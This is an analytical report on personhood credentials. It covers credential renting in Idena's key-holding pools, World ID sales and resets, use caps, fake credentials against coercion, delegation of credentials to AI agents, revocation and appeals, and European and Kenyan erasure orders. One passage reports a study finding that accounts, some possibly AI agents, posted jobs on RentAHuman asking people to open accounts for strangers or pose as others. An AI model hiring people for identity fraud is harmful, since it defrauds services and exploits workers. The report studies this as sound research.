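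Personhood credentials will probably be harder to move to post-quantum cryptography than websites. NIST's first post-quantum standards cover ordinary signatures and the exchange of encryption keys, but not blind signatures, accumulators or nullifiers. Methods such as Longfellow may adapt more easily because they prove in zero knowledge that an ordinary signature is valid. The issuer could switch to a post-quantum signature and the phone could prove that the new signature is valid, though the proofs might well take longer.

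Because personhood credentials use pseudonyms, the timing of a move to new cryptography matters. An updated Estonian card still carried its holder's name, so services recognised the same person. Replacing the function that produces nullifiers would make every holder of a personhood credential look new. Changing the key on World's OPRF servers would have the same effect. While the old function is still secure, Alice can prove to the forum that her old and new pseudonyms are both hers. Once somebody else can compute her old secret, they can give the forum the same proof and take over her account.

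## Renting, selling and delegating a credential

The remedies for theft and technical failure begin when somebody notices a problem, but probably nobody will notice when Alice rents out her credential. She has no reason to report it, and if somebody is forcing her to share it, she may be afraid to. The credential is genuine, so it passes every cryptographic check. A buyer with 500 rented credentials looks like 500 members to the forum. The separate pseudonyms that protect honest holders also keep the forum and the marketplace from noticing that the same 500 credentials were used at both.

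### Idena's rented keys

The most detailed record of this problem comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give every verified person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, traces its history up to May 2022.

Idena verified its members with puzzles instead of documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two orders, and members had to choose the order that told a story. Programs could not pass the test in those years. Because everyone took it at once, one person could keep up only two accounts, or very rarely three, though this estimate rests on anecdotes. Newcomers needed four rounds to reach full status, and people who kept missing or failing the test lost their accounts.

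Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's rewards, and withdrawing that money ended the account's verified status. The median reward was about $14 a round, so after ten rounds at that rate an account would have $28 locked. A seller could take the buyer's money, withdraw the $28 and leave the buyer with an unverified account. A buyer who kept the account would still have to pass the test every few weeks.

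Renting got around both obstacles. An operator paid people to take each test and kept the keys to their accounts. The first sign was many accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one program controlled them all. Then modified versions of Idena's software appeared that hid the keys from the people taking the tests. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, paid in local currency.

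Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator who paid 36 cents for half an hour's work at the Indonesian rate and collected the median reward would have kept more than $13 per person per round. Little is known about what operators actually paid.

Idena added warnings to the test screens, but few people seem to have acted on them. In March 2021 it let accounts delegate to a pool, which made pools visible and gave each pool a single vote. Operators no longer needed members' keys or a separate server for each account, so pools became cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, independent accounts fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%.

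Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All showed signs that the operator still held members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once or in quick succession. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. By May 2022, these entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

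The evidence that operators held the keys is strong. It is less certain that the members were "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given up, since some people may have been happy to let somebody else handle the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer it partly from silence: they found no advertising for key-keeping services, no lawsuits and no complaints from members. However, the operators of about 14% of accounts said openly that they paid people to take the tests. An Egyptian operator shared a picture of children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game. The 40% figure may well be too low, because it leaves out 84 smaller pools with another 21.5% of accounts. (Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens.)

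Investigators could find these pools because Idena's payments were public and each account had one permanent address. But a personhood credential holder has a different pseudonym at every service and could receive the rent in cash. Control of an issuer's credentials could be just as concentrated without the issuer being able to measure it.

### What people charge

There is less evidence about sales of World IDs. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk report that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verifications for World's app using credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation, published by Blockworks that July, that an ID had once cost $30. But an advertised price doesn't show how many IDs were sold, and both reports predate World's reset feature, which makes a purchased ID less reliable.

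It has since become easier to hire people for small tasks. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people and pay them. By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up by the company's count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February. About a third came through channels meant for software. That doesn't prove an AI wrote them, but some accounts posted a new job about every 30 seconds.

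None of the abusive jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar describe involved a personhood credential, but several involved lending one's identity in other ways.

| Job | Offers | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for somebody else | 8 | $13 |
| Signing up to financial platforms through a referral link, including an identity check | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as another person at work or in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
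| Helping with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |

The second row is the closest to a personhood check because the worker has to prove a real identity for a stranger's benefit. One account-opening offer paid $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, much more than the median.

These are asking prices, and employers had filled under 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a job required, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar give a median of $25 for abusive jobs, and Porcelli repeats it, but $25 is the median for all jobs on the site. The number of abusive jobs is also uncertain, because Mehta and Deshkumar sort 35 into categories but count 51 when they test filters for detecting them.

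### Limits and repeated checks

A cap on uses makes each rented credential less valuable. Suppose a buyer wants to appear as *M* visitors on one site, each credential allows *k* visitors per epoch, and renting one costs *p*. The buyer pays

*Mp*/*k*

per epoch. With a rent of $5, a thousand visitors cost $250 if *k* is 20 and $5,000 if *k* is 1. Porcelli points out that when *k* is 1, the renter gives up their own place on the site for that epoch. This will deter people who use the site themselves, but most of Idena's rented members probably had no other use for their accounts.

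The cap reduces privacy only slightly, because the site gets no information about who is renting. For the same reason, the site can't distinguish a rented token from one that Alice gave to her own software. The cap also limits how much someone can take from Alice by force, but it doesn't return her credential, and whatever the coercer uses counts against her allowance.

Repeated biometric checks are meant to keep the credential with the person who enrolled. World already offers one for sensitive occasions such as video calls. In *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, Nusca (2026) describes how the holder looks into a phone camera and an app compares the picture with the encrypted record from the Orb. Zoom and several financial companies are adopting the system. World concedes in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that there is no guarantee that a phone under the user's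 control is running the right software or that the camera picture is real.

Even a perfect check would mainly stop outright sales. A buyer in another country can't use Alice's face, but can pay her to look into the camera, as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles. A one-minute check would cost the buyer about 1 cent at the Indonesian wage above and 4 cents at the Russian one. Checks at every login would increase an operator's total cost and require people to be available at all hours. They would also be tiresome for honest holders, put a camera into activities that many people want to keep private, and exclude people whose phones can't run the check.

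The check protects Alice from a coercer who has only her key. If the coercer lives with her or employs her, the check gives them another reason to keep her close by.

### Making a sale risky

World's reset feature gives sellers power over buyers, as Idena's locked reward did. Alice can sell her ID and then reset it, which leaves the buyer with nothing. A sensible buyer will therefore pay little in advance. If an ID is worth 50 cents a day to a buyer and sellers usually reset after 20 days, it is worth about $10 in total, however long it could have lasted.

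Renting is again the weakness, because Alice has no reason to reset the ID if the buyer pays her every week for as long as it works. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that renting tends to follow when a system makes sales difficult, so a fall in sales may only mean that buyers have switched to renting. In World ID 4.0, a buyer who holds all of an account's keys could also try to replace its recovery agent, as a thief could.

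Resetting reduces Alice's privacy, because the issuer must be able to recognise her eyes and find her credential. A reset can help her escape a coercer if she can reach an Orb alone. But the coercer will notice when the old ID stops working, and may punish her or take the new one.

Other designs put the seller's own secret at risk. Porcelli mentions two, neither of them a standard or part of Privacy Pass. In the first, by Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues, anyone who uses a token more than a set number of times in one context reveals who they are. A simplified example shows how overuse can expose somebody when a single use does not. Suppose that Alice's secret is 6 and she may use her credential once per context. For the forum, her phone fixes the line

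*y* = 6 + 4*x*.

At her first visit the forum chooses *x* = 2 and her phone answers 14. That gives one point on the line, and every possible secret has some line through that point, so the forum learns nothing. If somebody uses the credential there again, the forum chooses another number, say *x* = 5, and gets 26. Now it has two points. The slope is (26 − 14)/(5 − 2) = 4, and the secret is 14 − 2 × 4 = 6. (A real system would also need a zero-knowledge proof that both answers lie on the correct line.)

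This punishes people who sell the same allowance twice, but not those who stay within the limit. It could also expose an honest holder, for instance if restoring a backup erases her phone's record that it has already used a token.

The second design, by Kretzler and Li, lets a buyer steal the seller's secret when the seller helps the buyer use a token. How well this deters selling depends on what else the secret controls. The threat would have meant little to Idena's rented members, whose operators already had their keys. An issuer could make it more serious by using the same secret for people's savings or government services, but then an ordinary theft would also do far more damage. Both designs are bad for victims of coercion, because someone who forces Alice to share her tokens could also get her identity or her secret.

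### Fake credentials for coercers

Online voting researchers have studied coercion for longer, because someone may be watching when a person votes at home. An older proposal, JCJ, lets voters hand a fake credential to a coercer or vote buyer. The fake looks real and appears to work, but the election doesn't count votes cast with it.

The voter has to get the real credential without the coercer watching. *TRIP* (2022) describes a way to do this in person. The voter goes into a booth, where a machine prints a real credential and one or more fakes on paper. On the way out, the voter shows an official any one of them.

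The machine must prove to the voter that one credential is real, since a corrupt election authority could otherwise hand out only fakes and keep the real ones. But it must not give the voter evidence that would also convince a coercer. TRIP meets both requirements through the order of the steps. For the real credential, the machine prints the first part of a proof before it receives a random challenge that the voter picks. For a fake, it receives the challenge first, so it can make up a proof that looks just as good. The voter knows which order the machine followed, but the printout doesn't show it.

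But a video of the session would show it. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) compares this to voters photographing their ballots and suggests banning recording devices from the booth, as polling stations do. It leaves the authorities to decide how strictly to enforce the ban. The registration process also calls the fakes "test credentials" and suggests harmless uses for them, such as showing friends how the system works, so having one needn't look suspicious.

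In a trial of TRIP with 41 doctoral students, 42.5% gave its usability a B or better. TRIP did worse than a simpler system that emailed people their credentials but required them to trust the registrar. Doctoral students are probably better than most people at following a procedure like this.

Fake credentials are the only one of these measures designed for someone under pressure. Alice can seem to obey by handing over a fake while keeping her real credential. Fakes also make buying less attractive, because a buyer can't tell whether a credential is real. But they work in elections because nobody sees which individual votes counted. If a coercer tries to open a marketplace account with a fake, the marketplace must either refuse, which exposes Alice, or let the coercer trade. A forum could accept fakes in a poll and discard those votes later, but it could hardly hide from the coercer that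 nobody sees the account's posts. Any service that discards fake votes also needs a way to separate them from real ones without linking votes to people, and whoever does this must not reveal the result to a coercer.

Fake credentials also don't stop people who are willing to rent out their real ones. Alice can sell her real credential to a buyer who trusts her, and an operator who pays only for results, such as Idena's rewards, would soon find out which credentials were fake.

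### When an AI agent acts for its user

Letting someone else use a credential can be legitimate. Alice may want an AI agent to book a table or read the forum for her. Whether that is acceptable depends on the forum's rules and on who is in control. Idena's operators decided what their members' accounts did, and many members couldn't stop them. But if Alice instructs the agent, limits what it may do and can dismiss it, she is still the one taking part.

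*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that people need a way to give agents explicit authority, and that agents should identify themselves as AI. Marc Stiegler's list of requirements, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation reproduces, includes being able to share only some of one's permissions, withdraw them later and say who is responsible for their use.

Copying Alice's secret to the agent would meet none of these. The agent could do everything she can, services couldn't tell the two apart, and she could end its access only by replacing her own key. Delegation schemes therefore give the agent its own key, with a record that a person has authorised it. When the permission ends, services stop accepting the agent's key, and Alice's credential and pseudonyms don't change.

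World released a test version of such a tool, AgentKit, on 17 March 2026, according to ForkLog (2026). A person can delegate their World ID to an AI agent, which can then prove to websites that a unique human is behind it (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). AgentKit works with x402, a system that lets agents pay for services.

According to the setup guide from Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, the user registers a crypto wallet in AgentBook, a public program on World's blockchain that links wallet addresses to verified people. Registration happens once and requires an Orb verification. The agent then signs a message with the wallet's key to start a verified session. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that a later version lets users connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex through a web interface that issues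 an access key.

The holder can dismiss such an agent by cancelling its access key, if the agent has no other way to sign. If the agent has the wallet's own key, either somebody must remove the wallet from AgentBook or websites must stop accepting it. Neither step requires cancelling the World ID. But if Alice's agent shows the same wallet address at the forum and the marketplace, the two sites can link its visits. Her own nullifiers would have prevented this.

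*AIP* (2026), an IETF draft for identifying agents, makes withdrawal more explicit. It uses one token to show which agent is acting, another to show who authorised it, and a list of what the agent may do. If an attacker takes control of the agent, a full revocation can cut it off immediately. However, the second token names the person who authorised the agent, so in this form it would defeat the purpose of a personhood credential.

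With Porcelli's anonymous tokens, Alice can delegate without a registry by giving her agent some of her tokens. To dismiss the agent, she stops giving it tokens and waits for the epoch to end.

All these schemes could make renting easier. Alice could charge a fee to authorise a stranger's agent while keeping her key, so she would risk less than somebody who sells a credential. If she has to register only once, she wouldn't have to turn up every few weeks, as Idena's members did. Idena's experience with delegation is a warning, because pools grew quickly once operators could run them openly and cheaply.

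Delegation did have one advantage for Idena, because it showed which accounts belonged to the same pool and so let the network count each pool as one voter. In May 2022 the independent accounts were only 27% of the total but had about 89% of the votes, which they used to change the rules. A website could similarly count all the agents run by one operator as a single visitor, however many people had authorised them. But it would need to know who runs each agent, and an operator who is renting credentials has good reason to hide that.

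## Who may revoke a credential, and how holders can contest it

An issuer that can revoke a credential for being rented out can also revoke a journalist's, and if banks, forums and marketplaces all ask for proof of personhood, the journalist could lose access to all of them. In *The Orb's Eye* (2025), an essay from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, Annett, Keagle and Giordano call this "engineered exclusion" and warn that it could suppress political participation. Adler and colleagues write that a hostile government could also stop dissidents from getting credentials, for example by controlling the hardware needed for enrolment.

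### Who can shut a person out

A holder needs to be able to cancel their own credential after a theft. But anyone who can impersonate the holder, such as a partner who has found the holder's back-up code, can use the same procedure to lock the holder out.

The issuer's power over Alice depends on what it has recorded. If it can't tell which key is hers, it can't cancel her credential specifically, though it can refuse to renew it. If it links her passport to her key so that it can cancel a stolen credential, it can also cancel her credential against her will.

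A state can cancel the passport that Alice used to enrol. Her credential keeps working until it expires, but she can't renew it without a valid passport. She is locked out within a month if the credential lasts 30 days, but it may not be for years if it lasts five years. Short expiry periods limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they also mean that Alice regularly needs the state's permission to keep proving she is a person online. In Porcelli's Clear Human Web, the state can stop her token refills by revoking the identity record in her wallet.

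A state can also act against the issuer. Yoti decided to halt its Digital ID app in Spain on 10 September 2026, after the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that existing users keep the app but get no more updates, and that an appeal could bring it back to the app stores. Users can therefore gradually lose their credentials because of a fine meant to protect them.

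A single service has the narrowest power. If the marketplace bans Alice's pseudonym, she keeps her forum account unless the two sites share a moderator, as Mozilla's PACT allows.

| Design | Holder | Issuer | State | Single service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of public keys | Cancel a key with a back-up code, if the issuer offers one | Remove a key or refuse renewal | Cancel the document needed for renewal | Ban a pseudonym |
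| World ID 4.0 | Remove a stolen key from the account | Revoke the IDs from a faulty Orb, as World's white paper proposes | Order World to stop scanning or erase data | Reject a nullifier it has banned |
| Clear Human Web | Report a theft | Refuse refills, or cancel everybody's tokens | Revoke the identity record | Turn away a visit, but not recognise the visitor next time |
| PACT | Nothing, once the phone is gone | Stop giving endorsements | No direct role | Withhold the next credential |

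### One issuer or several

The best argument for a single issuer is accuracy, because only an issuer that compares each newcomer with everyone else can promise one credential per person. A single issuer can also respond to a security failure without coordinating with others.

In another paper called *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly in the US and Europe, and found that they disagreed about who should issue credentials. Some wanted a single issuer that everyone could trust, while others wanted several, so that each could notice if another misused data. Governments were the most trusted issuers in all six situations, from banking to social media, and non-profits came second. But one participant didn't want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance", and another feared that a small group of issuers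 would abuse its power. One participant asked for a credential that lasts 30 days, six months or a year and sends a reminder before it expires. The sample is too small to show what most people want, and 65% of the participants had a background in technology.

The main objection to a single issuer is that anyone it rejects has no other issuer to turn to, which is one reason Adler and colleagues prefer several. Suppose each of three issuers wrongly cancels 1% of its credentials, and their errors are independent. Someone enrolled with all three would have a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of losing all three credentials. But if all three issuers rely on the same passport, a single mistake at the passport office could end all three credentials, and the extra issuers would offer little protection.

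Having several issuers also lets a cheat obtain several identities. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, 1,000 people who enrol with all three can cast 3,000 votes and outvote 2,900 people who enrolled with only one.

Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this. A service could choose issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Or issuers that rely on the same identity card could privately check whether an applicant has already used it with another issuer. Both would stop many cheats, but they would also remove the protection that a second issuer gives against wrongful revocation. If Alice's state cancels her credential, she can't get one from the neighbouring state, and if issuers share a list of used cards, they will all turn her away unless they make an exception for cancelled credentials.

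Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would make extra identities expensive instead of forbidding them. According to IPTF, he argues that the cost of holding *N* identities should grow as *N*². If one costs $1, three cost $9 and a thousand cost $1 million, so a person who needs a few pseudonyms can afford them, but not enough to swing a vote.

It is hard to see how independent issuers could charge such prices, since each would need to know how many credentials an applicant already had from other issuers. IPTF presents its prototype as fitting this idea, but the prototype's deposit is refundable and rises only in proportion to the number of identities, at 0.1 ether each.

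### Registries that outlast their issuers

IPTF's prototype is meant for cases where an issuer goes bankrupt, falls under sanctions or turns against its holders. Alice proves her identity once, for instance with a passport, and a program on Ethereum adds an entry for her to a public registry. From then on, services check her proofs against the registry and never contact the issuer. If her government later cancels the passport, it can't remove her entry. People whose government refuses them a passport can enrol with other evidence the registry accepts, such as an email account.

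But nobody can remove a fraudster either. If a corrupt official sells 900 genuine passports in invented names, all 900 entries stay valid. The revocation that IPTF plans to add would help victims of theft and fraud, but it would also give somebody the power to remove entries, which the registry was designed to prevent. IPTF doesn't settle who should have that power.

For now, the design relies on limiting how many false entries anyone can create. The deposit is one limit. Another, which IPTF has specified but not yet built, would require each newcomer to get three vouches from existing members, who could each give only two in their lifetime. The 900 invented people could give 1,800 vouches, enough to admit 600 more. Those 600 could admit another 400, and so on, for a total of at most 1,800 additional false entries. That is much better than unlimited growth, but the registry could still contain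 up to 2,700 false entries.

### Pseudonym parties

In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) proposes replacing permanent credentials with tokens issued at in-person events called pseudonym parties, held every week, month, quarter or year. Attendees gather in an enclosed space, and the organisers close the entrances at a fixed time. As people leave, an organiser scans one code from each person's phone or a piece of paper. The organisers then publish the list of codes, and anyone who attended can check that it has no more codes than there were people present. Each code becomes an anonymous token that works until the next event.

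Organisers of in-person events don't need names, documents or biometrics, because a person can only be in one place at a time. Ford argues that only death or permanent incapacity should deprive anyone of digital personhood. Someone who has lost every document, and even their memory, could start again at the next event.

An exclusion is also unusually easy to contest. At a small event, an attendee whose code is missing from the list can complain on the spot, refuse to sign the list as a witness, and go to a different event next time, all without giving a name.

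The main objection is that everyone has to attend in person. Events in different places must close their doors at the same moment so that nobody can attend two, which means that an event held at noon in one country takes place at 3 a.m. in another. Ford suggests varying the time, or dividing the world into three regions of about eight time zones each and accepting that a few people near the borders will collect two tokens. People who miss an event because of work lose their vote until the next one, which could be a year away. They could prove they were elsewhere by letting the organisers track their location during the event, but they would give up some privacy. Prisoners may not be able to take part.

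Organisers could also invent an event and fake the video evidence, so Ford would send randomly chosen volunteers to other locations as secret witnesses. To protect people under coercion, Ford borrows the idea of real and fake credentials from online voting. Attendees would collect both in a private booth. An attendee whose abuser is waiting outside could use the real credential in the booth to delegate their vote to someone they trust, then leave with only a fake.

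Since everyone gets a new random token at each event, services would also find it hard to make a ban last longer than one period. This limits both the damage from a wrongful ban and the punishment of a fraudster.

### Contesting a decision without giving a name

All the other designs need a way to correct mistakes. An issuer may turn away an honest newcomer after a false match, cancel a batch of credentials because of a faulty scanner, or believe a false report of theft.

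A holder may not learn that the issuer has revoked her credential, since the issuer may have no contact address for her. She would then find out when a service rejected her proof, and she might not be able to tell whether revocation or a software fault was the cause.

If the marketplace bans her, she can appeal under her pseudonym. Her phone can prove that she holds the secret behind the pseudonym, and the marketplace can show her the complaints from its own records. Neither step requires her name. But if a thief used that secret to cheat buyers, the proof doesn't help, because the thief could give it too. She would have to show when the theft happened, perhaps with a police report, which would identify her.

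An appeal to the issuer is harder to keep anonymous. The issuer has to check that Alice is a real person who holds no other valid credential, so she must show her passport or have her eyes scanned again. The issuer then learns which person is contesting which credential. The zero-knowledge proofs still hide what she did online, unless the dispute is about that activity. Suppose the issuer suspects that an operator controls her credential because its activity closely matched that of 500 others. To show that she was acting for herself, Alice might have to reveal her accounts at several services, which would link her pseudonyms.

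Published proposals say little about how to handle such disputes. Adler and colleagues want services to make their rules easy to find and understand beforehand, because strict enforcement also catches honest people who break a rule by accident. They call for audits and democratic oversight of issuers. They also mention a global consortium modelled on ICANN, which coordinates internet names and has a policy council, a committee of governments and public meetings. But their recommendations to governments and standards bodies don't include an appeal procedure, a standard of evidence or a duty to notify the holder.

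According to IPTF, zk-promises, a 2025 design by Shih and colleagues, lets an issuer update, suspend or revoke an anonymous credential after granting it. An issuer could presumably use the same mechanism to lift a suspension after a successful appeal, but someone would still have to hear the appeal.

Existing systems don't always handle simpler mistakes well. Ide and Sharma found that Proof of Humanity, which relies on vouching and videos, had no way for applicants to correct errors in their registration. A user of BrightID, another vouching system, complained that people who hadn't set up recovery contacts could never get their accounts back and had to create new ones. One interviewee trusted banks partly because their customer support is easy to reach. An issuer that doesn't know its customers would find it hard to offer comparable support.

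### Erasure and the need to remember

Holders may also want an issuer to erase their data. European data protection law gives people this right in many circumstances, and Adler and colleagues suggest a "right to be forgotten" for holders who no longer trust their issuer. But an issuer needs its records to recognise people who enrol twice. If it deletes Alice's iris template but leaves her credential valid, she can enrol again and have two. If it also cancels the credential, she can enrol as a new person and escape her old bans. The issuer can prevent both by keeping enough data to recognise her, but then it hasn't fully erased her data.

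Annett and colleagues object to this permanence, arguing that it binds a person's identity to the system, "limiting cancellation or revocation", and would leave holders exposed if the system became corrupt. This criticism is fair for iris templates but less so for credentials, since World can cancel an ID and issue another. They recommend standards for revocability, proof of deletion and no storage of biometric data except for live checks. The storage limit would rule out biometric deduplication.

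World took the opposite position in its arguments to BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority leading the European investigation. It said that letting users cancel their IDs and erase their iris codes already had significant drawbacks, and that making storage depend on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose of the World-ID system". This seems overstated, because somebody who erases their data and enrols again still has only one valid ID, as long as World cancels the old one. They can vote twice or evade a ban, but World's own reset feature already allowed that every 14 days. The stronger argument is that World can't enforce even a 14-day wait without keeping a record of the person for that long.

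In a decision announced on 19 December 2024, BayLDA rejected World's position and ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase the iris codes collected through its European operations between July 2023 and December 2024 (English text in BayLDA, 2025). The foundation must also get explicit consent before it stores codes and compares them with those of newcomers, and must give people a way to have their data erased. BayLDA gave the same orders for the shares into which World had split the codes, although World had argued that the codes were not personal data, especially once it could no longer recombine the shares.

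BayLDA's president, Michael Will, said users would have an "unrestricted opportunity to enforce their right to erasure" (Euronews, 2024). But World appealed, and the deadlines start only when the decision becomes final. The foundation would then have a week to erase the data and a month to set up a procedure for erasure requests. BayLDA set a penalty of €50,000 for each main order the foundation fails to carry out, and reserved the right to impose fines as well.

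Spain acted earlier, in March 2024, when the AEPD ordered World to temporarily stop collecting data there, an order the National Court upheld, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). The law firm Letslaw says the AEPD's reasons included scanning minors and not letting users withdraw their consent. World then made a binding promise to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until Bavaria's final decision, the Polish regulator UODO reports in *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii*.

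In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month. It said its new system made the data anonymous once it left the Orb, and that the Worldcoin Foundation, to which BayLDA had addressed its orders, no longer processed any data. The AEPD replied with a formal warning on 13 February (PPC Land, 2026). The company postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

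In its warning, which does not find that the company broke the law, AEPD (2026) reasons that an iris code may still be biometric data because its purpose is to show that a person hasn't registered before. The agency also doubts that users fully control the data on their own phones, since they can reach it only through the company's app. It could not find an explanation in the company's privacy documents of how people could exercise their rights over their biometric data. Holders would need that information before they could contest a decision.

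In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. After such a deletion, an issuer must also cancel the credentials of the people affected, or they could enroll a second time. People who never asked to leave then lose access because of an order meant to protect their data.

Permanent registries face a similar conflict. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU regulators, adopted guidelines on blockchains. The right to erasure applies in full under them, whatever the technology, according to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026). The board advises against putting readable personal data on a blockchain and recommends recording only cryptographic evidence that the data exists, such as a keyed hash. IPTF's registry already hides people's details this way, but it would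 keep the tag from Alice's passport even if she deleted the secret on her phone.
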